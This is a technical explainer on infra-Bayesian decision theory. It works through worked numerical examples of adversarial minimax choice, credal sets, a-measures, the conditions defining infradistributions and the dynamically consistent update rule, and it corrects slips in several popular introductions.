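The table is worth 0.3 to the agent if the agent moves first and 0.7 if Murphy does. If the agent commits to a route and Murphy then places the jam, the bridge guarantees 0.1 and the tunnel guarantees 0.3, so the agent takes the tunnel. If Murphy has to place the jam first and the agent hears about it, the agent gets 0.9 when the tunnel is jammed and 0.7 when the bridge is, so Murphy jams the bridge.

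Randomizing can close this gap. Suppose the agent takes the bridge with probability 1/3, and Murphy knows these odds but can't see which route comes up. The expected utility is then 1/3 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.5 with the tunnel jammed, and 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.5 with the bridge jammed. If Murphy moves first, it can limit the agent to the same 0.5 by jamming each route with probability 1/2. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a finite zero-sum game if both players can randomize and neither sees how the other's randomization came out. The adversary's mixtures do matter here, because without them an agent that moved second would still get 0.7.

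Now suppose Murphy can see the agent's coin and jams whichever route it picks. The plan that was worth 0.5 is now worth 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × 0.3, or about 0.23. The agent would do better to always take the tunnel, which is worth 0.3.

An explanation therefore has to specify what Murphy sees, because calling the problem a zero-sum game doesn't settle what the agent can expect. In Kosoy's thesis, the adversary sees the agent's choice in each round before responding. She notes that a random choice can be strictly better than any definite one, and that her framework can accommodate this by treating each set of odds as a separate option. Murphy then sees that the agent has chosen "bridge with probability 1/3", but not the result of the random draw. The 2020 introduction instead ruled out built-in randomness, so the agent had to get its randomness from the environment, where Murphy may be able to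 interfere with it.

Matolcsi's prize-winning explanation is unclear about what Murphy knows. In an example about predicting bits, the agent starts by guessing at random, is sometimes right, and infers that Murphy can't be completely unconstrained. A reader asked whether Murphy knows how the agent generates its random numbers. The inference depends on the answer, because if Murphy can't see the guesses, half of them will be right on average even if the law lets Murphy do anything. In the longer post, Murphy chooses after the agent has acted, so the inference holds.

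Hiding the coin from Murphy would secure the 0.5. But in a comment on the longer post, Kosoy warns that it would leave the theory unable to represent problems like Newcomb's, although she allows that some of them might still be represented in a more complicated form.

### What the adversary stands for

Kosoy herself uses the image of an adversary. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she says that minimizing over the set is "as if" an adversary were selecting a distribution from it. In her thesis she writes that decision theory with credal sets has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game but a different interpretation. The opponent in a game is a real agent or algorithm, while the opponent here represents the agent's aversion to the uncertainty it can't quantify.

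One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. One road takes residents to the beach, another takes them to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The expected total number of leisure trips is fixed, but the split between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the light settings, which the residents know before they leave. Suppose residents make 1,000 leisure trips and 500 trips on the crossing road. If every light is green for one minute and red for one minute, Kosoy's formula gives a total wait of 500 minutes, whatever the split. The city could instead give beach drivers 1.5 minutes of green and 0.5 of red, with the reverse for cinema drivers. The total would then be 375 minutes if everyone went to the beach and 875 if everyone went to the cinema.

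The maximin rule picks the even one of these two settings. Nobody in this city wants drivers to wait. The residents move second and may respond to the lights in ways the planners can't predict. Letting an adversary move second is a convenient way to allow for every possible response.

People seem to reason like this about ordinary bets. Kosoy describes the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn the same as a $100 bet on black from it, and less than either bet on the first urn. No single probability of red can explain this, because the expected values of the two bets on the second urn would add up to $100, so if they were equal, each would be $50, the same as for the first urn. A credal set can explain it. If the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, each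 bet on the second urn has a lower expectation of $40. In the language of games, it is as if someone chose the urn's contents, within that range, after hearing which colour you had picked. This shows that the rule describes a common human attitude, but not that the attitude is wise.

### What Wentworth's sketch leaves out

Wentworth calls the agent Bayesian, but his sample has one maximum over policies and one minimum over a single set. It has no place for several laws with different weights, so it doesn't show how the agent learns. Adding a move by chance easily fixes this within game theory. In the comments under the 2020 introduction, Appel says that a draw from the agent's prior picks the law, and Murphy then chooses from whatever that law allows. The earlier rain example, with its two weighted ranges, is a game of this kind.

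The sketch also doesn't mention regret, although game theory has a version of that too. Kosoy's thesis discusses work by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband on a repeated zero-sum game in which one player doesn't know the payoff table and has to learn it by playing. They measure regret against what the player could guarantee if it knew the table, and their setting is a special case of hers. A later paper by Appel and Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extends a very general theory of regret bounds to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. A newcomer who knew only how to solve a zero-sum game would still need to learn all of this.

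The third omission is the offset in an a-measure. In game terms, Murphy picks a distribution at the start, taking every branch into account. An agent that makes an observation and then treats the rest of the game as a new game may therefore prepare for the wrong distribution, as in Shah's example. A game theorist could describe the remedy as continuing the original game and using the offset to record what Murphy has already secured or given up on other branches.

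Because of these omissions, Wentworth's sketch covers the choice of a policy at the start, under one law, and little of what happens afterwards. They don't make the comparison with a game wrong.

### Is the agent paranoid?

A reader of Matolcsi's explanation called infra-Bayesianism "maximally paranoid" and expected it to do worse than ordinary Bayesian reasoning in environments that aren't hostile. A commenter on the 2020 introduction had raised a similar worry. This commenter wrote that in the worst case they would have a stroke in the next few seconds and die, but that they don't choose their policies by how well those policies do in that case.

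Kosoy replied that the agent doesn't either, because a hypothesis in its prior can put an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. In her summary, an agent following the theory assumes the worst only about what is both unknown and unknowable.

In another exchange under the same post, a commenter imagined someone playing a slot machine while a meteor might come through the ceiling at any moment, and wanted to ignore the meteor. Appel answered that this is more or less what happens. Suppose the agent gives 95% of its weight to the hypothesis that the game will go on as normal and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen. If the worst case under the second hypothesis is the same for every action, death, then that hypothesis adds the same amount to every action's score and can't affect the choice.

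The commenter objected that a meteor doesn't make all actions equal, because there would still be some value in tearful goodbyes, and a maximin agent would spend a lot of time on them. Appel agreed that it would if it had complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, but not if the meteor belonged to a separate hypothesis with a small weight. In that case it would do only things that cost very little if there was no meteor, such as calling its parents. Some illustrative numbers show the effect:

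| Plan | Normal hypothesis | Meteor hypothesis, worst case | Weighted 95% to 5% | Pooled into one set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play all day | 0.8 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Call parents, then play | 0.799 | 0.05 | 0.762 | 0.05 |
| Spend the day on goodbyes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

An agent that assigns weights to its hypotheses makes the call and then plays, while one that pools them into a single set spends the day on goodbyes. The meteor hypothesis would need about 91% of the weight for the weighted agent to spend the day on goodbyes too.

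How paranoid the agent is therefore depends on which doubts its designer puts within a single hypothesis and which the designer splits across separate hypotheses. Kosoy's reply works if the agent has a hypothesis that limits the relevant risk. If none of its hypotheses limits the chance of a stroke, the agent will keep planning for the worst no matter how many healthy years it observes, even though a person could have learned from those years that the risk is limited. "Unknowable" here has to mean unknowable to an agent with those hypotheses.

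Matolcsi agreed that the theory was unnecessarily paranoid. But he thought Kosoy would say that ordinary Bayesianism isn't really available as an alternative, because its hypotheses must describe the world completely. He considered it an advantage that laws can be less detailed, though he doubted that an agent could do well without infeasibly detailed ones.

In his longer post, he also worries about what the agent does when things go well. He imagines an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as one would expect with Murphy, an evil deity, in charge. Then the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its laws explains why Murphy would allow this good luck, so the agent has no plan for the situation and might as well touch the stove.

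The story is a joke about a real gap in the guarantee. Suppose the agent's law guarantees it a utility of 0.2 a day if it leaves the stove alone, and touching the stove lowers its utility by 0.2. If, for reasons that none of its laws covers, the agent would actually get 0.7 a day without touching the stove, it can burn its hand every day and still get 0.5. A policy that does this can have low regret against the law, because 0.5 is well above the guaranteed 0.2. Murphy would have no reason to provide such good days just to provoke the burns, since he could have held the agent to 0.2.

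Kosoy called the story a misinterpretation. She replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, and that any learning agent has to explore. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already burned its hand many times, and that it was odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee that it would stop. Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out the behaviour, but argued that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if this might help under some plausible hypothesis. She then proposed a stricter requirement that would exclude the behaviour, but soon withdrew it because two hypotheses can be true at once without any policy being optimal for both. Matolcsi seems right about the guarantee. It is less clear that a sensible algorithm would ever act like this, and Matolcsi himself felt that one of his policies with this failure built in was contrived.

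## Is an infradistribution just a convex set of probability distributions?

In the games described so far, Murphy always picks from a convex set of probability distributions. Larsen's introduction treats these sets as the central object of the theory and calls any such set an infradistribution.

Kosoy and Appel use "infradistribution" for something more general than a convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy tells Filan that they call such a set a "crisp" infradistribution, and that it is one of the simplest types. When a reader asked in the comments what it meant to model the world with a set of distributions, Larsen replied that each hypothesis is really a set of a-measures, but the definition in the post stayed the same. Another reader thanked him for making infradistributions feel intuitive, as something like interval-valued probabilities. That description fits a credal set over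 two outcomes very well, but it leaves out the scale and offset of an a-measure.

Two of Larsen's examples also contain slips. In the two-bit world, he supposes that the agent knows the first bit is 1 and is unsure about the second. He then swaps the bits, writing of complete uncertainty about the first and representing the agent's knowledge by every distribution in which the second is 1. Those distributions divide their probability between worlds B (0, 1) and D (1, 1), but they should divide it between C (1, 0) and D.

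The other slip is in his version of the infinite bit string example, where the hypothesis is that every odd-numbered bit is 0. His formula includes a distribution if every string with positive probability has zeros in all the odd places. But independent fair coin flips give each infinite string probability zero, so they meet this condition even though each odd bit is 1 with probability 1/2. Kosoy's wording in the interview avoids the problem by requiring that, with probability 1, all the odd bits are 0.

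### Turning measures into points

Shimi's post, from January 2021, covers the full definition. Kosoy and Appel answered his questions and commented on drafts, and he admits that he may not understand every proof. He expects a careful reading to take between two hours and an afternoon.

The first part of the post relates the theory to earlier work, including a paper by Kosoy on forecasting with incomplete models. The forecaster in that paper needs only a convex set that contains the true distribution and that it can compute with, even if it can't compute the distribution itself. So Kosoy was already using convex sets as incomplete hypotheses, but her guarantees, like those of logical induction, were about predictions and not decisions. The last part of the post covers one line of the theory, which leads to problems involving predictors.

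Shimi explains infradistributions for the case of finitely many outcomes. Kosoy and Appel's definition covers infinitely many, such as all the endless histories an agent might live through, and this requires functional analysis. Shimi cuts the histories off at a fixed length, so a measure is a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and an a-measure is that list with the offset appended. Both are points in ordinary space, so linear algebra is enough.

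For instance, if the two outcomes are rain and dry, (0.3, 0.7; 0) is the ordinary distribution that gives rain a probability of 0.3. An option's value at a point is the sum of each outcome's mass times its utility, plus the offset. The rain ticket has utilities (1, 0), so its value at this point is 0.3.

An sa-measure (the s is for "signed") may also have negative masses, as long as the offset is at least their total size. This ensures that no option with utilities between 0 and 1 gets a negative value. For example, (−0.2, 0.1; 0.2) is an sa-measure. Among such options, the rain ticket gets the lowest value, −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

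Shimi's wording needs two small corrections. He requires the total size of the negative masses to be less than the offset, which would exclude ordinary distributions, since they have no negative masses and an offset of 0. Kosoy and Appel's condition allows the two to be equal. Shimi also places sa-measures in a space with no negative coordinates, which would exclude the points that distinguish them from a-measures.

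### What the conditions do

An infradistribution is a set of sa-measures that meets seven conditions. Shimi goes through them one by one.

| Condition | What it requires | Effect on the agent's valuations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonempty | At least one member | Gives the agent something to take the minimum over |
| Closed | The set contains its limit points | None |
| Convex | The set contains all mixtures of its members | None |
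| Upper complete | Adding any sa-measure to a member gives another member | None |
| Minimal points are a-measures | The members that matter have no negative masses | A better payoff never lowers an option's value |
| Bounded | The scales of those members have a ceiling | Limits how sharply value responds to utility |
| Normalized | Utility 0 everywhere is worth 0, and utility 1 everywhere is worth 1 | Fixes the two ends of the scale |

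The earlier argument about mixtures and limit points applies unchanged to a-measures. Upper completeness doesn't change the minimum over the set either, because an sa-measure never contributes less than zero, so adding one can't lower any option's value. For example, adding the sa-measure (−0.2, 0.1; 0.2) to the distribution (0.3, 0.7; 0) gives (0.1, 0.8; 0.2). The rain ticket's value is still 0.3 (0.1 + 0.2), and the dry ticket's rises from 0.7 to 1 (0.8 + 0.2). Shimi says that the added points have strictly more measure and expected utility. The argument doesn't depend on this, and it isn't true in the example, where the total mass falls from 1 to 0.9 and the rain ticket's value doesn't change.

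Kosoy and Appel add these useless points because they require equivalent hypotheses to count as one. They prove that adding any further point to a closed, convex, upper-complete set would change the value of some option. So if two such sets differ, the agent values some option differently under each.

Strictly speaking, then, a credal set becomes an infradistribution only after completion. The original distributions can still be identified as the minimal points, which are the members that can't be obtained by adding a nonzero sa-measure to another member. Only minimal points affect the agent's valuations.

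A reader of Kosoy and Appel's technical post asked why sa-measures were needed if the minimal points had to be a-measures anyway. Appel replied that some a-measures can be reached from others only by adding an sa-measure. For example, getting from (0.3, 0.7; 0) to (0.1, 0.8; 0.2) requires taking mass away from rain, which adding an a-measure can't do. If completion added only a-measures, it would miss such points, and two sets that give every option the same value could still differ after completion.

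Appel also recalled that the two of them had changed their minds about three times over which kind of completion to use. In a later technical post, they dropped sa-measures and let utilities be any bounded numbers, including negative ones. The only addition that is then always harmless is a larger offset. That post came out while Shimi was finishing his own. He mentions it but says he won't discuss it, so his seven conditions describe the first version of the theory.

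Without the condition on minimal points, an option can lose value when one of its payoffs rises. This happens, for example, with outcomes x and y and the set generated by (1, 0; 0) and (−0.5, 1; 0.5). An option that pays 0.5 on x and nothing on y gets 0.5 from the first point and 0.25 from the second, so it is worth the lower of the two, 0.25. If the payoff on x rises to 1, the two values become 1 and 0, and the option is worth nothing. When Shimi introduces the condition, he says that it comes from the mathematics and that measures without negative parts behave better. He gives the more persuasive reason later, when he shows that the agent's valuations never fall as utilities rise and that this depends on the condition.

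If a set meets every condition except normalization, shifting and rescaling its values will usually fix it without changing how it ranks options. Suppose a set gives 0.2 to an option with utility 0 everywhere and 0.7 to an option with utility 1 everywhere. An option that it values at 0.5 then gets (0.5 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.6. This fails only if the values of the utility-0 and utility-1 options are equal, because the formula then divides by zero. In that case, the worst the agent can expect is the same whatever it does.

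### The same object as a curve

Shimi next explains that an infradistribution can also be described without the set, by the rule that the set gives for turning utilities into values. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two descriptions are equivalent. Each infradistribution gives a rule that is normalized, concave and continuous, and under which a value never falls when a utility rises. Each such rule comes from exactly one infradistribution. They call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality.

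A rule for valuing options is concave if a blend of two options is always worth at least the same blend of their values. Half a rain ticket and half a dry ticket together pay 0.5 in any weather, so the blend is worth 0.5, although each whole ticket is worth only 0.3. Under a single probability distribution, the value of a blend always equals the blend of the values, so the rule is linear. Described this way, an infradistribution differs from an ordinary distribution only in that it can be concave.

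Shimi's picture, which he credits to Appel, assumes that only one outcome is possible. An option is then a single utility u between 0 and 1. An a-measure with scale m and offset b values it at mu + b, which is a straight line when plotted against u, and the infradistribution takes whichever line is lowest at each point. For instance, the a-measures (2; 0) and (0.5; 0.5) give

value of u = min { 2u, 0.5 + 0.5u }.

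A utility of 0.2 gives 0.4 and a utility of 0.6 gives 0.8. The lines cross at u = 1/3, where both give 2/3, so the curve has a corner there.

We can recover the set from the curve by collecting every line that stays on or above the curve between 0 and 1. The minimal points are the two original lines and their mixtures, which pass through the corner with slopes between 0.5 and 2. Lowering any of these lines would put part of it below the curve. An sa-measure is a line that never goes below zero in this range, so adding an sa-measure to a line above the curve leaves it above the curve.

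If only one outcome is possible, there is only one probability distribution, and so only one credal set, which assigns u the value u. With an infradistribution, the values can follow any continuous, concave curve that runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) without falling.

The picture also helps with a disagreement among the texts about where concavity comes from. Kosoy and Appel say it comes from the convexity of the set. Shimi says it doesn't depend on any property of the set, and he is right, because the lower of two straight lines is concave even without the mixtures. Larsen says the sets must be convex for the duality to hold. This is true in the sense that, without the convexity condition, many different sets would share one curve, so the curve wouldn't determine a single set.

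### The condition Shimi couldn't explain

Shimi writes that he doesn't know where the boundedness condition matters, and asks readers to accept it as a mathematical simplification. Kosoy and Appel explain that the condition means they don't have to close a set again after an update, and they use it in many of their proofs about belief functions. They call it convenient but not essential, and their official definition requires only the weaker condition that the agent's valuations be uniformly continuous. Roughly, this means that a small enough change in utilities makes only a small change in value, whatever the utilities were to begin with.

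In the one-outcome picture, an a-measure's scale is the slope of its line, so the stronger condition, which puts a ceiling on the scales, limits how steep the curve can be. Consider an agent that values a utility of u at √u. This curve is concave and runs from 0 to 1 as required, but it is very steep near zero. Raising the utility from 0 to 0.0001 raises the value from 0 to 0.01, a hundred times as much, and the ratio grows without limit as the change gets smaller. If no scale were above 2, raising the utility by 0.0001 could raise the value by at most 0.0002.

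The square-root rule is uniformly continuous, so it counts as an infradistribution under the first definition. Kosoy and Appel later made the limit on steepness compulsory, which excludes it. Shimi may have had trouble finding a use for the weaker condition because it has no effect in his setting. With finitely many outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1, any nonempty set of sa-measures gives uniformly continuous valuations.

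### An example no credal set can match

The one-outcome curves already go beyond credal sets, but an example with two outcomes shows more clearly how an agent's choices would differ. Take the infradistribution generated by two a-measures over x and y:

- all the mass on x with no offset, (1, 0; 0)
- half a unit of mass on y with an offset of 0.5, (0, 0.5; 0.5)

An option with utility p on x and q on y has a value equal to the smaller of p and 0.5 + 0.5q. This value is 0 when p = q = 0 and 1 when p = q = 1, so the example is normalized.

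| Option | First a-measure | Second a-measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on x, 0 on y | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on x, 0 on y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 on both | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 on both | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The second option has half the utilities of the first, but both have a value of 0.5. No credal set over x and y can give these values, because halving an option's utilities halves its expected utility under every distribution, and so halves the minimum. If an agent with a credal set is indifferent between the first option and a sure 0.5, it must also be indifferent between the second option and a sure 0.25. The agent in this example prefers the second option to a sure 0.25.

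An ordinary credal set can lead to this odd-looking preference. Suppose there was originally a third outcome, z, with a utility of 1, and the agent's credal set came from two distributions. One put all its probability on x, and the other split it evenly between y and z. Now the agent learns that z didn't happen. The first distribution gave z no probability, so it becomes (1, 0; 0). The second keeps its 0.5 of mass on y, and the 0.5 × 1 that z contributed to its expected utility becomes the offset, which gives (0, 0.5; 0.5). Halving the prize on x leaves the payoff on z at 1, and it doesn't change the expected utility under the second distribution, which gives x no probability.

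In both a-measures, the scale and the offset add up to 1. Kosoy and Appel later named infradistributions of this type "cohomogenous" and suggested an interpretation much like the example, in which either the experiment goes ahead, or it never starts and the agent gets a utility of 1. In another type, which they call "homogenous", every minimal point has an offset of 0 but the scales can vary. Credal sets belong to both types, since an offset of 0 and a total of 1 force the scale to be 1.

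The example also shows that the answer depends on which outcomes the credal set covers. No credal set over x and y gives these values, but the original one over x, y and z does, as long as z keeps its utility of 1. Any infradistribution with bounded scales and offsets can be represented in a similar way, by adding two imaginary outcomes, a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. The a-measures are shrunk until scale plus offset never exceeds 1. The offset then becomes the probability of the win, and any remaining probability goes to the loss.

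In the one-outcome example, halving (2; 0) and (0.5; 0.5) gives (1; 0) and (0.25; 0.25). The first becomes an ordinary distribution with all its probability on the real outcome. The second puts 0.25 on the real outcome, 0.25 on the win and 0.5 on the loss. Halving every value leaves the agent's ranking of options unchanged. It is therefore possible to think only in terms of credal sets, but this requires the extra win and loss outcomes, which an a-measure replaces with one number.

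### What credal sets keep and lose

Gelb's course mostly covers credal sets. Gelb states that they are a special case of infradistributions and gives their older name, crisp infradistributions, in a footnote. Readers therefore learn the same mathematics that Larsen presents, but with the correct name.

Credal sets are enough to choose a policy by its lower expectation and to define regret and learnability. They lack a dynamically consistent update, although Kosoy tells Filan that an agent can do without one by choosing a whole policy in advance and following it. In the example with z, such an agent would have to remember the original set and what z would have yielded.

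Much of the recent research also stays with credal sets, which can express a lot. In Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), each hypothesis in one family recommends a single action in each situation and predicts nothing about the others. For the recommended action, it allows every distribution in which the expected sum of the reward and a score for the next state is at least some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.7, the reward is always 0.3, and the next state scores 0.6 if good and 0.2 if bad. The hypothesis then allows any probability of at least 0.5 for the good state, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

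Kosoy and Pathak find another credal set in existing work on "smoothed" adversaries in online learning, which can't concentrate their probability too heavily. With a six-sided die, for example, such an adversary might be allowed to choose any distribution that gives no face a probability above 1/3.

Aryal and colleagues needed an agent that updates as it goes, so their program uses a-measures. The program leaves out most of the points that the definition adds to complete the set. It stores only the minimal points that aren't mixtures of other minimal points, much as one can store a polygon by listing its corners. For the example with x and y, this means storing two a-measures of three numbers each, although the full infradistribution has infinitely many members. The method works only when the number of corners is finite. It wouldn't work for the square-root rule, because every point along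 that curve has its own tangent line and none of these lines is a mixture of the others.

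## How does the agent update, and do the introductions explain it correctly?

An agent needs a-measures mainly to update. A reader of *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, who knew some linear algebra but no measure theory, wondered whether a simpler rule would work. The agent would keep a convex set of distributions, drop any that the evidence rules out, and judge each action by its lowest expected value under those that remain. The reader suspected that this was wrong but couldn't say why.

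Shimi's introduction gives two reasons. The simple rule forgets how well each distribution predicted the observation, and it breaks dynamic consistency.

### What separate updating loses

Suppose an agent has lost its phone in a dark room. Its credal set comes from two distributions, one favouring the desk and one favouring the sofa. The agent can search only one place, and finding the phone is worth 1. Under the desk distribution, searching the desk finds the phone with probability 0.7, and searching the sofa finds it with probability 0.2. The sofa distribution swaps these probabilities.

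A red light now blinks near the desk. The desk distribution gave this a probability of 0.8, and the sofa distribution gave it 0.2. Suppose the light doesn't change the chances of success within either distribution, so it matters only as evidence about which distribution is better.

Neither distribution ruled out the light, so the simple rule keeps both. Each search then has a lowest expected utility of 0.2, so the agent is indifferent between them, just as it would be if it had seen no light. Multiplying each distribution by the probability it gave to the light would preserve the information about how well each one predicted it. But with no other change, this makes a worst-case rule choose according to the distribution that predicted the light less well, as in Shah's example.

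Kosoy and Appel show what else is needed with a coin game in which the observation is equally likely in both of two possible environments. The agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. In the COPY environment, the reward is 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in.

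| Plan | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Name the opposite side | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The maximin plan is always to say "tails". Both environments gave heads a probability of 0.5, so seeing the coin land heads doesn't favor either one. If the agent then considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

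It has forgotten what it would have earned if the coin had landed tails. It would have said "tails", which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected utility in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, the two answers compare as follows:

- "Heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.
- "Tails" is worth 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS.

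The lowest values are 0.25 and 0.5, the same as in the table, so the agent says "tails" as planned.

These amounts depend on the agent's plan, as Kosoy told Filan. Suppose the agent had mistakenly committed to saying "heads" when the coin lands tails. That branch would then contribute 0 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, the agent would now do better to say "heads", which has a lowest value of 0.25, than "tails", which has a lowest value of 0.

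Shimi's main illustration of dynamic consistency is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is stranded in a desert and promises to reward a driver for a lift to the city. The driver is good at reading people and leaves behind anyone who would break the promise on arrival. The example shows why commitment can help, but it depends on the driver's ability to predict the hitchhiker. Shimi also mentions Kosoy and Appel's coin game as a less obvious case. Nothing in that game predicts the agent, so the inconsistency comes from the worst-case rule alone, which makes the game a better illustration of what the offset is for.

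### Why follow the earlier plan?

In the comments on the 2020 post, a reader asked why the earlier self should be right and the later one wrong. The reader changed one payoff, so that saying "heads" after heads earns 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS. Always saying "tails" still guarantees 0.5, while naming the side that came up guarantees only 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, "heads" guarantees 0.1 from then on and "tails" guarantees 0. The later self therefore strictly prefers to abandon the plan of always saying "tails", whereas in the original game it was indifferent.

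Kosoy replied that one could ask the same about Bayesianism, since a prior is subjective and nothing forces later beliefs to follow from it by Bayes' rule. She suggested imagining an earlier self with the power to decide how its later selves act. She pointed out that regret bounds measure performance with respect to the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She acknowledged that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust a later self's reasoning more than its own.

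The comparison with Bayes' rule leaves out a difference. A Bayesian's expected utility is a sum over branches, so a plan that is best overall is also best on every branch with nonzero probability, and the agent loses nothing by sticking to it. In the reader's game, by contrast, the infra-Bayesian gives up a guaranteed 0.1 because of rewards on a branch that didn't happen.

Someone designing an agent has a strong reason to make it consider the branches together. Over 1,000 games without feedback, an agent that always says "tails" can expect at least 500 in either environment. An agent that considers each branch separately will name the side that came up, and can expect only 300 in REVERSE HEADS. The case is weaker for an agent that plays once and has already seen heads.

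Another reader described someone who first learns only the payoffs for the heads branch and chooses "heads". A voice then tells them that a coin was tossed and what the rewards would have been if it had landed tails. The reader doubted that this should change the choice, since the options and their payoffs are the same as before.

Appel compared the case to counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $10 because it landed tails. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $100, provided it expected you to pay on tails. People who would hand over the $10 already accept that a branch that didn't happen can affect what they should do. Anyone who would refuse has a principled reason to reject the infra-Bayesian update as well.

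### The rule

The full rule, equivalent to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, applies to every a-measure in the set. Aryal and colleagues write its main step as

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L equals 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the others, and g is the utility the agent gets from each history. The calculation has three steps:

1. Remove the part of the measure that doesn't fit the observation.
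2. Calculate the expected utility that this part contributed, and add it to the offset.
3. Normalize the whole set again by shifting and rescaling its values.

After the first two steps, utility 0 everywhere has some value c, and utility 1 everywhere has some value d. The agent subtracts c from every offset, then divides every scale and offset by d − c.

In the original coin game, the first two steps give COPY a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5, and REVERSE HEADS a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.25. In the worst case, a constant utility of 0 is then worth 0.25 and a constant utility of 1 is worth 0.75. Subtracting 0.25 from each offset, then dividing the scales and offsets by 0.5, gives both environments a scale of 1, with offsets of 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. "Heads" is now worth 0, the lower of 1.5 and 0, and "tails" is worth 0.5, the lower of 0.5 and 1, so the agent prefers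 "tails".

The rule keeps the agent consistent because the first two steps only rearrange a sum. Before the observation, a plan's value under each a-measure is the utility from the observed branch, plus the utility from the other branches, plus any earlier offset. Afterwards the sum is the same, but the last two amounts are combined in the new offset. Rescaling doesn't change how plans rank under the set. The argument assumes that the agent hasn't changed its mind about what it would have done on the other branches.

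A Bayesian can ignore the other branches because their contribution cancels. Suppose a single distribution gives the observation a probability of 0.2, and the other branches contribute 0.5 to expected utility. The first two steps give a scale of 0.2 and an offset of 0.5, so utility 0 is worth 0.5 and utility 1 is worth 0.7. Rescaling gives a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, which is the ordinary conditional distribution. Any other contribution would also cancel. Aryal and colleagues state this result for agents whose uncertainty consists only of weighted mixtures, and use it to check their program.

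With several distributions, the contributions usually differ and can't all cancel. The agent therefore has to know how well it would have done in situations it will never face. Shimi points out that the rule lets an agent make decisions as they come up while staying consistent with its original plan, but doesn't solve the problem of calculating the utility from those situations.

### The same light with two values of g

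The lost phone example shows how much the excluded branches can matter. Suppose first that g is 0, meaning the agent would have got nothing if it hadn't seen the light. The desk and sofa distributions keep scales of 0.8 and 0.2, with no offsets. Utility 1 is worth the lower of these, 0.2, so the agent divides both scales by 0.2. The desk distribution ends with a scale of 4 and the sofa distribution with 1.

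Now suppose g is 1, so the agent would have got the best possible result without the light. Each distribution's offset is the probability it gave to "no light", which is 0.2 for the desk distribution and 0.8 for the sofa distribution. Utility 0 is now worth 0.2 and utility 1 is worth 1. After the agent subtracts 0.2 and divides by 0.8, the desk distribution has a scale of 1 and an offset of 0, while the sofa distribution has a scale of 0.25 and an offset of 0.75.

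| g | Search | Value under desk distribution | Value under sofa distribution | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Desk | 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | Sofa | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Desk | 0.7 | 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Sofa | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 = 0.925 | 0.2 |

With g = 0, the sofa distribution gives the minimum value for both actions, and the agent searches the sofa even though the light was near the desk. With g = 1, the desk distribution gives both minimums, and the agent searches the desk. A large scale or offset raises a distribution's values, so Murphy tends to avoid that distribution.

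Under the maximin rule, the agent searches the sofa after seeing a light near the desk, even though this looks absurd. If the agent gets nothing without the light, the plan to search the desk has an initial expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 under the desk distribution and only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under the sofa distribution. The plan to search the sofa has 0.16 and 0.14. Both plans do worst under the sofa distribution, where the light rarely appears, so the agent chooses the plan that does better there.

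An agent that has really lost its phone would search whether or not it saw the light, so neither extreme describes it well. Suppose it would search the sofa if there were no light. That search contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 under the desk distribution and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 under the sofa distribution. If the agent searches the desk when it sees the light, its total is 0.6 under either distribution. If it searches the sofa instead, its total is 0.2 under the desk distribution and 0.7 under the sofa distribution. Searching the desk therefore guarantees 0.6 and searching the sofa only 0.2, so with a realistic g the agent searches the desk when it sees the light, as most people would.

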